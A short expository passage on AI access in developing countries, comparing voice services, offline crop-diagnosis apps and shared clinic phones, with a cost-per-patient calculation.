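AI voice services need fewer complements than apps and can reach far more people, because many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone. The phone service in Odisha, which added AI only later, more than paid for itself but did little to raise farmers' incomes. Voice services also don't let a caller show the system a diseased leaf.

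On-device crop apps such as Nuru can examine a leaf offline, but they need a smartphone, which the poorest families can't easily afford. The apps also don't supply missing records or improve management.

Sharing a device can solve more of the cost problem. Suppose a rural clinic buys a phone and a solar charger for $250, uses them for two years, spends $120 a year on data and has a nurse who sees 5,000 patients a year. The equipment and data would cost about 5 cents per patient, close to the 4 cents that Penda's clinics paid for the AI. So a phone that would cost a poor family a month's income is a minor expense for a clinic, a school or a farm adviser.

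This favours uses in which one trained person serves many others. A villager can benefit from a nurse's phone without owning a device, paying for data or having any digital skills, but a carpenter who wants AI to find customers and answer their messages needs her own phone every day.
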